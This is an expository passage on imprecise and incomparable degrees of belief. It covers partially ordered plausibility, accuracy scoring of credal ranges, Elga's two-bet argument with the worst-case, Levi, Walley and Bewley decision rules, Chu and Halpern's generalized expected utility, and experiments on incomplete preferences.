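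Arnborg describes the proof as informal, and its third step needs repair. He relies on the claim that a partially ordered field can always be totally ordered. The complex numbers are a partially ordered field if one number ranks above another whenever their difference is a positive real number. They can't be a totally ordered field, because squares are never negative in a totally ordered field and i² is −1. The theorem therefore needs a further condition to exclude fields of this kind.

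The step from lists to the unanimity rule also needs an argument, since a person might decline to rank two events even though every entry for one is larger. Multiplication provides part of that argument. In the earlier six-horse example, three judgements together implied that twice the probability of "d, e or f" is at least twice that of "a, b or c", but finite cancellation didn't justify dividing by two. In a partially ordered ring, multiplying both sides of a comparison by a degree above 0 preserves it. If the person also believes that some coin is fair, 1/2 is one of the degrees, and multiplying by it gives the missing comparison. Conditional beliefs and a few fair gambling devices can thus replace the stronger cancellation condition in some cases.

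Zimmermann also found that, under certain conditions, each such degree can be written as s + a × t, where s and t are ordinary comparable degrees and a is incomparable with everything strictly between 0 and 1. In the urn, let a be the unknown proportion of black among the 60 black or yellow balls. Then black has degree 0 + a × 2/3, yellow has 0 + (1 − a) × 2/3, and "red or black" has 1/3 + a × 2/3. The lower probability is s and the upper probability is s + t. These two numbers leave out a, so they don't show that black and yellow vary in opposite directions.

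Arnborg concludes that analysis with sets of distributions is universal, and compares it with Dempster-Shafer theory on an example of Andrew Gelman's. A boxer will fight a wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A reliable witness reports that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining evidence in Dempster-Shafer theory, gives each of these two outcomes a belief of 1/2. With a set of distributions, the coin becomes as uncertain as the fight.

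This is another case of dilation, with the same form as White's painted coin. Dempster's rule keeps the belief in heads at 1/2, as White wanted, but only by using the coin toss to move the belief that the boxer wins from complete uncertainty to 1/2. Gelman was dissatisfied with both answers. Arnborg prefers the set-valued answer, because whether the report favours heads or tails depends on how likely the boxer was to win, which nobody knows.

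### Why joins escape

The theorem about rings does not apply to lattice-valued possibility, because one can undo addition in a ring but not a join. In a ring, if a + c = b + c, subtracting c shows that a = b, so x + x = x only when x is 0. But a join satisfies x ∨ x = x for every x.

In the urn valued by its compositions, the join cannot be addition in a ring. "Red" and "black or yellow" exclude each other, and each is possible under every composition, so each has the highest degree, 1. Their union is certain and also has degree 1. If the join were ring addition, 1 + 1 would equal 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides would make certainty equal to impossibility. Arnborg and Sjödin exclude such systems by requiring that the degree of a union strictly increase whenever the degree of one part does. They note that requiring only that it never decrease would lead to completely different conclusions.

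Some joins pass this test. Hardy treats the events themselves as a scale, with the union of disjoint events as its addition. If each event is its own degree, disjoint events have disjoint degrees, and the union and one event determine the other. Joins become irreversible only when mutually exclusive events can have overlapping degrees. For example, the degrees of red and black overlap when an event's degree is the set of compositions that allow it.

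Whether reason requires strict increase depends on what the degrees mean. If they record which sources consider an event possible, adding a second possibility that the same sources already allowed should not change the degree. If they record how likely the event is, the degree should rise, as with each extra ticket in the 1,000-ticket lottery.

### Norton's objection

In *Probability Disassembled* (2007), the philosopher of science John Norton objected to treating any such list of requirements as a package. He separated the assumptions behind the probability calculus into groups, gave counterarguments to some, and recommended using only those that suit the problem at hand. The assumption that any two degrees of support can be compared is one of those that need to be justified for each problem. On Norton's view there is no universal logic of induction, so one can't assume in advance that evidence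 for a claim about the climate and for a claim about copper prices falls on one scale.

Arnborg thinks the proposal is reasonable but hard to carry out, because finding out what sort of calculus each set of assumptions produces takes a lot of work. He also complains that Norton mixes facts about how people reason with claims about how they should. This is a fair reply to evidence that people's comparisons are intransitive, which framing effects or limited attention could explain, but a weak reply to the objections to comparability, because Keynes's walker and Schoenfield's detective are supposed to be reasonable people who have thought the matter through.

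Arnborg and Sjödin also make a practical argument: every real use of plausibility aims at a decision, so one must eventually be able to say that one event is more plausible than another. They take this to support at least a partial order, but it does not establish a total order. Whether a decision requires comparing two particular events depends on how people should choose between bets on unranked events.

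### Accuracy

A more recent argument for exact beliefs concerns how close they come to the truth. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which penalizes a belief held to degree x by (1 − x)² if it is true and x² if it is false. Someone who gives an event probability p expects the penalty p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² from announcing x, and this is smallest when x equals p. A score is called strictly proper if, like this one, it gives forecasters their lowest expected penalty only when they announce exactly what they believe.

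In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane looked for a similar score for forecasts that consist of a lower and an upper probability. They proved that no strictly proper score for such forecasts can be a single real number. They did find one that consists of several numbers, compared in order of priority like the letters of words in a dictionary. It works under certain rules for choosing between uncertain penalties.

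Schoenfield drew a stronger conclusion in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017). The Brier score shows how an argument like hers works. Suppose a person's belief that the ball is black is the whole range from 0 to 2/3. Here are some ways of scoring the range, next to the score for the exact belief 1/3:

| Belief in black | Penalty if black | Penalty if not black |
|---|---|---|
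| exactly 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 2/3, scored by the average penalty in the range | 0.481 | 0.148 |
| 0 to 2/3, scored by the largest penalty in the range | 1 | 0.444 |
| 0 to 2/3, scored by the smallest penalty in the range | 0.111 | 0 |

If the range is scored by its average or largest penalty, the person would do better to believe black to degree 1/3, whatever the colour of the ball. If it is scored by its smallest penalty, the range does better than 1/3 whatever the colour. But the range from 0 to 1 then never receives any penalty, so the best policy is to have no opinion about anything, including fair coins.

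No outcome between these two results favours the range. Let t be the penalty if the proposition is true and f the penalty if it is false. For exact beliefs, √t + √f is always 1. If the sum for a range is more than 1, some exact belief has a penalty at least as low in both cases and lower in at least one. If the sum is less than 1, the range has a lower penalty than some exact belief in both cases, so nobody should hold that exact belief. A person who thinks exact beliefs are right for coins and dice can therefore accept only a sum of 1. Some exact belief then has the same two penalties as the range, so accuracy gives the person no reason to hold the range instead.

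Schoenfield concluded only that if evidence like that about the urn requires a range, then rationality requires something that an interest in accuracy alone cannot justify. That is awkward mainly for accuracy-first epistemologists, who want to derive all norms of belief from accuracy.

The argument against ranges again depends on real numbers, here as scores for accuracy. A score that gives every state of belief a single penalty in each case puts all states in a total order of accuracy, and someone who doubts that beliefs are totally ordered may doubt this too. Suppose we compare a range with an exact belief of 1/3 that a ball is black, taking each member of the range separately. If the ball is black, the members above 1/3 are more accurate than the exact belief and those below it are less accurate. If the ball isn't black, the reverse is true. The range and the exact belief are then incomparable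 in accuracy. This blocks the argument, but it also means that accuracy gives no reason to prefer a range.

Ben Levinstein defended a view of this kind in 2019. He argued that if a person's belief is indeterminate, meaning that no single number describes it correctly, there is also no single fact about how accurate it is. He suggested that such beliefs can arise because people can reasonably differ over how much avoiding error matters compared with gaining truth, and someone who hasn't settled that question may have no settled degree of belief. In 2020, Dominik Berger and Nilanjan Das found the earlier arguments against ranges far from decisive, but they proved further results and concluded from them that there was little hope of reconciling ranges with the accuracy-first programme.

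In 2025 Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet showed how to reward people for honestly reporting a set of distributions despite the impossibility results. The forecast's user first announces how they will combine the members of the set, for example by averaging them or preparing for the worst, and the score depends on a random choice among such methods. A forecaster who misreports the set then does worse under at least one method that might be chosen. Because the reward depends on what someone will do with the forecast, it gives people a reason to report an imprecise belief truthfully but not a reason to have one.

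## Choosing between bets when beliefs are incomparable

A person who cannot rank two events may still have to choose between bets on them, so a theory of incomparable beliefs needs a rule for choosing. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that no acceptable rule exists and concludes that a perfectly rational person has an exact probability for everything. He allows that two perfectly rational people may have different exact probabilities given the same evidence.

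### Two bets with a certain profit

Elga's argument uses a pair of bets, which we can place on the urn:

- Bet one loses $10 if the ball is black and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet two wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 otherwise.

The person decides whether to take bet one and is then immediately offered bet two. They know in advance that both offers are coming, learn nothing about the urn in between, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, because one wins and the other loses.

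If p is the probability of black, the expected profit is 15 − 25p dollars for bet one and 25p − 10 dollars for bet two.

| Black balls in the urn | Bet one | Bet two | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 6.67 | −1.67 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | −1.67 | 6.67 | 5 | 0 |
| unknown | −1.67 to 15 | −10 to 6.67 | 5 | 0 |

Bet one is favourable if there are fewer than 54 black balls, and bet two if there are more than 36. At least one is favourable whatever the mixture, so a person with an exact probability always takes at least one. For someone who holds the whole set of distributions, each bet is favourable under some distributions and unfavourable under others. Such a person might decline bet one, then decline bet two, and end up with nothing.

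Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would never do this, because they can see in advance that taking both bets leaves them $5 better off whatever colour the ball is. He doesn't claim that they must take both, since someone who thinks black very unlikely does better with bet one alone. His own example uses a range from 10% to 80% for the probability of rain, but he notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range.

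### Four rules

The worst-case rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, ranks options by their lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. That value is −$1.67 for bet one and −$10 for bet two. Declining a bet is worth $0, so a person who follows the rule and considers each bet by itself declines both. The rule also yields the popular choices in Ellsberg's pairs.

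Levi's rule allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution, subject to further conditions that depend on the person's values. Taking bet one is best if there are fewer than 54 black balls and declining it is best if there are more, so the person may do either. They may also take or decline bet two.

Walley's more lenient rule excludes an option only if another option beats it under every distribution. It agrees with Levi's rule when there are only two options but can differ when there are three. Suppose the person must choose one of bet one, bet two and $2 for certain. The $2 beats bet one if there are 47 or more black balls, and it beats bet two if there are 43 or fewer. Neither bet beats it under every distribution, so Walley's rule allows it. Levi's rule excludes it because, whatever the mixture, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $2.50.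 The worst-case rule requires choosing the $2.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people compare options by the unanimity rule and, if it doesn't rank them, keep what they have. A person who starts with no bets declines bet one, because it loses money on average if there are more than 54 black balls, and declines bet two for a similar reason. A person who already holds bet one keeps it. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore choose differently if they start in different positions.

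If the person considers each bet separately, Levi's and Walley's rules allow them to pass up the $5, and the worst-case rule and Bewley's rule require them to. But the person knows that both offers are coming, so they can also compare the four possible plans.

| Rule | Each bet considered separately | The four plans compared |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | decline both | take both |
| Levi | take or decline each | any plan except "neither" |
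| Walley | take or decline each | any plan except "neither" |
| Bewley, starting with no bets | decline both | take both |

Every rule rejects the plan of taking neither bet, because taking both is better by $5 under every distribution. Levi's rule allows taking bet one alone, which is best if there are at most 36 black balls; bet two alone, which is best if there are at least 54; and both bets, which is best in between. People with exact probabilities choose among these same three plans.

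### Carrying out the plan

A person who has compared the plans must still decide about bet two when the time comes. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can predict that decision. They will take bet two if they have taken bet one, because the two bets together guarantee $5, and decline it otherwise, because its worst case alone is a loss of $10. Taking bet one therefore leads to $5 and declining it leads to nothing, so they take bet one.

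Elga had overlooked this. In his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that the worst-case rule escapes his criticisms, and credits Seidenfeld and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with pointing this out. He adds that the rule has the drawback of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information. In the earlier example of dilation, someone who could bet on heads only after the announcement would pay up to 5 cents not to hear it.

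Under Bewley's rule the outcome depends on what counts as the status quo. Suppose someone who takes bet one then treats holding it as the status quo. Adding bet two would leave them with $5, which is better than bet one alone only if there are more than 36 black balls, so they would decline bet two. They foresee that taking bet one would leave them with bet one alone, which is not better than nothing under every distribution, so they decline bet one as well. If the status quo is instead the plan they have adopted, they adopt the plan of taking both bets and keep to it.

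Levi's and Walley's rules give a person who has declined bet one no reason to take bet two. Elga considers three additions that would:

- Declining bet one narrows the person's beliefs. They discard every distribution on which declining was a mistake, which leaves p between 0.6 and 2/3, and bet two is then favourable under all of them.
- Declining bet one commits the person to a plan to take bet two.
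- The person may decline either bet, but the sequence of declining both is irrational.

His objection to the first is that someone's decision not to bet is no evidence about the urn, just as putting on a raincoat shouldn't make a person more confident of rain. Against the other two, he compares a person who has declined bet one with a person who has only ever been offered bet two. Both have the same beliefs, face the same possible gains and losses, and care only about money. So, he argues, rationality can't require only one of them to take bet two.

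He also considers rules that turn a range into exact betting odds, such as using its midpoint. People who followed that rule would treat black as having a probability of 1/3 and take only bet one. Elga objects that if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability of 1/3, it is strange for it to justify paying exactly $33.33 for a ticket worth $100 if the ball is black. His errata add a point from the philosopher Sarah Moss, that people who use midpoints don't bet like people with exact probabilities. Suppose we draw a ball, put it back and draw again. "Black, then black" has the range 0 to 4/9 and "black, then not black" has the range 0 to 1/4. The midpoints of these two ranges add up to about 0.347, but the midpoint for a black first ball is 0.333.

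Elga's argument combines two demands. The person must not follow a sequence of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available sequence, and at each choice only what lies ahead may matter. These demands never conflict for someone with an exact probability, because the same value of p guides every choice. They can conflict when some options are unranked, and a defender of incomparable beliefs can give up either one. Levi gave up the first, because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions and thought that requiring it would make people's judgements too rigid over time. Defenders of resolute choice, such as the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, give up the second and hold that it can be rational to carry out a plan because one has adopted it.

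Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions if those assumptions are dropped. The second demand looks weaker than Elga suggests, since people have an obvious reason to coordinate their choices when they know both offers are coming. But he is right that a set of distributions is not enough to guide a person through a sequence of choices. They also need a plan or a rule that refers to their earlier choices, which someone with an exact probability does not need.

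### Trades that end in a sure loss

Besides letting a person pass up a certain gain, permissive rules can let them lose money they already have. Suppose they hold both bets, which together guarantee $5. Levi's and Walley's rules let them give up bet two for nothing, because bet one alone might be worth more than $5. Later they may give up bet one for nothing too, because it might be worth less than $0. Each step was permissible, but they have lost a guaranteed $5. This can happen because bet one is incomparable with both $5 and $0, even though $5 is better than $0, which is the pattern that distinguishes a gap from a tie.

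Bewley's rule prevents this. A person who follows it trades only if the trade is an improvement under every distribution, so a series of such trades can't leave them worse off under any distribution.

This protection fails if the person's comparisons are inconsistent. Suppose they rank red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as the popular choices in Ellsberg's bets suggest. They start with a ticket on black and a ticket on "red or yellow", exactly one of which will win. They pay a cent to swap the first for a ticket on red and another cent to swap the second for one on "black or yellow". Exactly one of the new tickets will win, so they have lost two cents for certain.

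The ranking of events on five states led to the same kind of loss. Icard's 2016 theorem, from *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, covers both cases, since no probability function fits either set of comparisons. If some function fits a person's comparisons, each swap is at least fair under that function, provided the fee is small enough, so a series of such swaps can't lose money in every state. If none fits, the comparisons, written as inequalities, add up to a contradiction, and the comparisons in that sum give the swaps that together lose money in every state.

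Icard's theorem doesn't require anyone to make further comparisons. Under the unanimity rule, red and black are unranked, and every value of p strictly between 0 and 2/3 fits the remaining comparisons, so a person who leaves red and black unranked is safe. The person with the six horses left "d, e or f" and "a, b or c" unranked, although their other judgements implied a ranking. They are safe too, because their judgements fit a function that gives d, e and f a probability of 1/3 each. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep one's comparisons consistent with each other, but not to accept all their consequences.

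The theorem also assumes that the person judges each swap separately. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to all their tickets together would refuse the first swap in the Ellsberg example. Before the swap, they are certain to hold one winning ticket. Afterward, they would hold tickets on red and on "red or yellow", and the expected number of winning tickets could be anything from 2/3 to 4/3.

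### Expected value without numbers

To calculate an expected value, one multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility (how good it is for the person) and adds the results. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, replace each part of the calculation by something more general:

- Probabilities become the values of a plausibility measure, which may be incomparable.
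- Utilities become elements of any set with a relation of "at least as good as", such as "terrible", "acceptable" and "terrific".
- Multiplication becomes an operation ⊗ that combines a plausibility and a utility into an element of a third set.
- Addition becomes an operation ⊕ on that third set.

If an act can lead to the outcomes x, y and so on, its generalized expected utility is

(Pl(x) ⊗ u(x)) ⊕ (Pl(y) ⊗ u(y)) ⊕ …

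where Pl(x) is the plausibility of getting x and u(x) is its utility. Chu and Halpern require little of the parts. The order and grouping of terms must not affect ⊕, an outcome that is certain must be worth its own utility, and the ranking of utilities must carry over to the third set. The relation that ranks the final results need not be complete or even transitive.

Let the plausibility of black be the function p, as in the earlier treatment of sets of distributions. If ⊗ and ⊕ are ordinary multiplication and addition for each p, bet one has the value (1 − p) × 15 + p × (−10) = 15 − 25p. Declining has the value 0 for every p. If we rank functions by the unanimity rule, the bet and declining are incomparable, as in Bewley's theory. If we rank functions by their lowest values, declining ranks higher, as under the worst-case rule. The two rules use the same beliefs, utilities and arithmetic,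 and differ only in how they rank the results.

The arithmetic can also change, for example when a person ranks bets by their worst possible outcome, however unlikely. An event then has plausibility 0 if it is impossible and 1 otherwise. The operations are 1 ⊗ x = x and 0 ⊗ x = ∞, and ⊕ takes the smaller of two values. Bet one has the value −10, because 15 and −10 are both possible and −10 is smaller.

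Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts has a representation of this kind. Their construction uses each event as its own plausibility and each outcome as its own utility. ⊗ pairs each event with its outcome, and ⊕ collects the pairs. The "expected utility" of bet one is then a list of what it pays in each state, which only describes the bet. The construction ranks these lists the way the person ranks the bets, so the theorem doesn't show that people have anything like an expected value in mind.

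Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, ask a more demanding question. A decision rule converts any combination of tastes and beliefs into a ranking of acts, and the question is which rules one can reproduce without changing the tastes and beliefs that the rule starts from. They prove that this is possible exactly when a rule meets two conditions:

1. It ranks acts whose utility is the same in every state according to that utility.
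2. It treats two acts alike if they give every level of utility the same plausibility.

The worst-case rule meets both conditions. Choquet expected utility, a well-known rule that Schmeidler proposed for lower probabilities and similar measures, fails the second. Suppose a person is certain that a ball is red or black but has a degree of belief of 0 in each colour separately, and also in yellow. One bet pays $1 for red, $2 for black and $3 for yellow. Another pays $3, $2 and $1 respectively. The person's degree of belief in each payment is 0 for both bets, so the second condition requires treating them alike. But Schmeidler's rule values the first at $1 and the second at $2, because the person is certain of receiving at least $1 from the first and at least $2 from the second.

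If only the order of the utilities and plausibilities must stay the same, a weak version of the first condition is enough. It requires only that the rule rank guaranteed outcomes by their utility. Almost all rules do this, including Schmeidler's, so Chu and Halpern describe generalized expected utility as a universal decision rule.

### Does the general theory guide anyone?

Chu and Halpern's theory fits every decision rule, so it can't recommend one. They anticipate the complaint that it "offers no guidelines" and reply that this is a feature, since they wanted a framework for studying rules, not another rule. They also show how to add constraints one at a time, by matching Savage's axioms with conditions on the plausibilities, the utilities and the operations. Savage's axioms require, for example, that any two acts be comparable and that the parts on which two acts agree not affect their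 ranking. Someone designing software that makes decisions for people could choose the conditions that suit the user's beliefs and tastes.

This helps someone who already knows which conditions they want. Many natural conditions rule out no preference relations. For example, Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation still has a representation if we require that ⊕ preserve the ranking, that plausibilities add up over disjoint events, and that adding an impossible outcome change nothing. The person with the urn would learn from the theory to compare 15 − 25p with 0, but not whether to compare them by their worst cases, under every distribution, or in some other way.

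### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Measuring incompleteness is difficult because experimenters usually observe choices, and a person who has to choose will choose something even if they have no preference. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people compare two gambles by preferring either one, ranking them the same, or answering "I don't know". Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online. The gambles depended on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. Each participant compared 25 gambles with one that paid $9 if the word wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and the same 25 with one that paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was.

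To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers, used the estimate to predict their choice in a new question, and paid them according to that prediction. The estimate excluded "I don't know" answers.

In total, 39% of the participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but only in about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave this answer did so in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the option. When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In another test, with 200 new participants, the researchers hid some payments or made them hard to calculate, and 76% answered "I don't know" at least once.

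The researchers also asked participants how likely a verb was and whether they were certain of their answer. The 47% who weren't certain could give a range, which was 19 percentage points wide on average. If incomparable beliefs were the main cause of incomplete preferences, these people should have said "I don't know" much more often than the others. They said it only slightly more often, at 43% against 36%, and people with wider ranges didn't say it more often than people with narrower ones. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, 37% still said "I don't know" at least once.

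Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the main cause is uncertainty about tastes. Suppose a person is sure that the probability of a verb is 1/3. The gamble that pays $14 or $2 is worth $10 on average, and the one that pays $9 or $11 is worth about $9.67 but is much safer. If the person doesn't know how much they value safety, they may be unable to rank the two, even though their belief is exact. The mathematician Robert Aumann described such preferences in 1962 with a set of utility functions and one probability distribution, while Bewley used a set of distributions and one utility function.

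In a second part of the experiment, participants had to choose a gamble from each of the same pairs. When they had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals, which 95% of participants made at least once, as incompleteness that people don't notice. But with dozens of comparisons, random mistakes at a rate of 14% would also produce at least one reversal for nearly everyone. Better evidence for their interpretation is that reversals were most common in the comparisons for which other participants were most likely to say "I don't know".

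Other experiments suggest that more of the incompleteness comes from uncertain events. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found in one experiment that about half the participants made choices that conflict with a large class of models with complete preferences. These models assume that mixing each of two options with the same certain payment doesn't change which one a person prefers. In a second experiment, they tested models that drop this assumption against models that drop completeness. About half the participants behaved as a generalization of Bewley's theory predicts, and Cettolin and Riedl ruled out mistakes and distorted probabilities as explanations. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, also found that when people's choices conflict with expected utility, even flexible models of complete preferences often can't explain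 those choices.

None of these experiments measures incomparable beliefs directly. A person may hold a set of distributions and still rank every pair of gambles, for example by their worst cases. Nielsen and Rigotti's low rate of "I don't know" answers therefore doesn't show that most beliefs are exact. A person who can't choose between two gambles may also have exact probabilities and be unsure only how much risk to accept.
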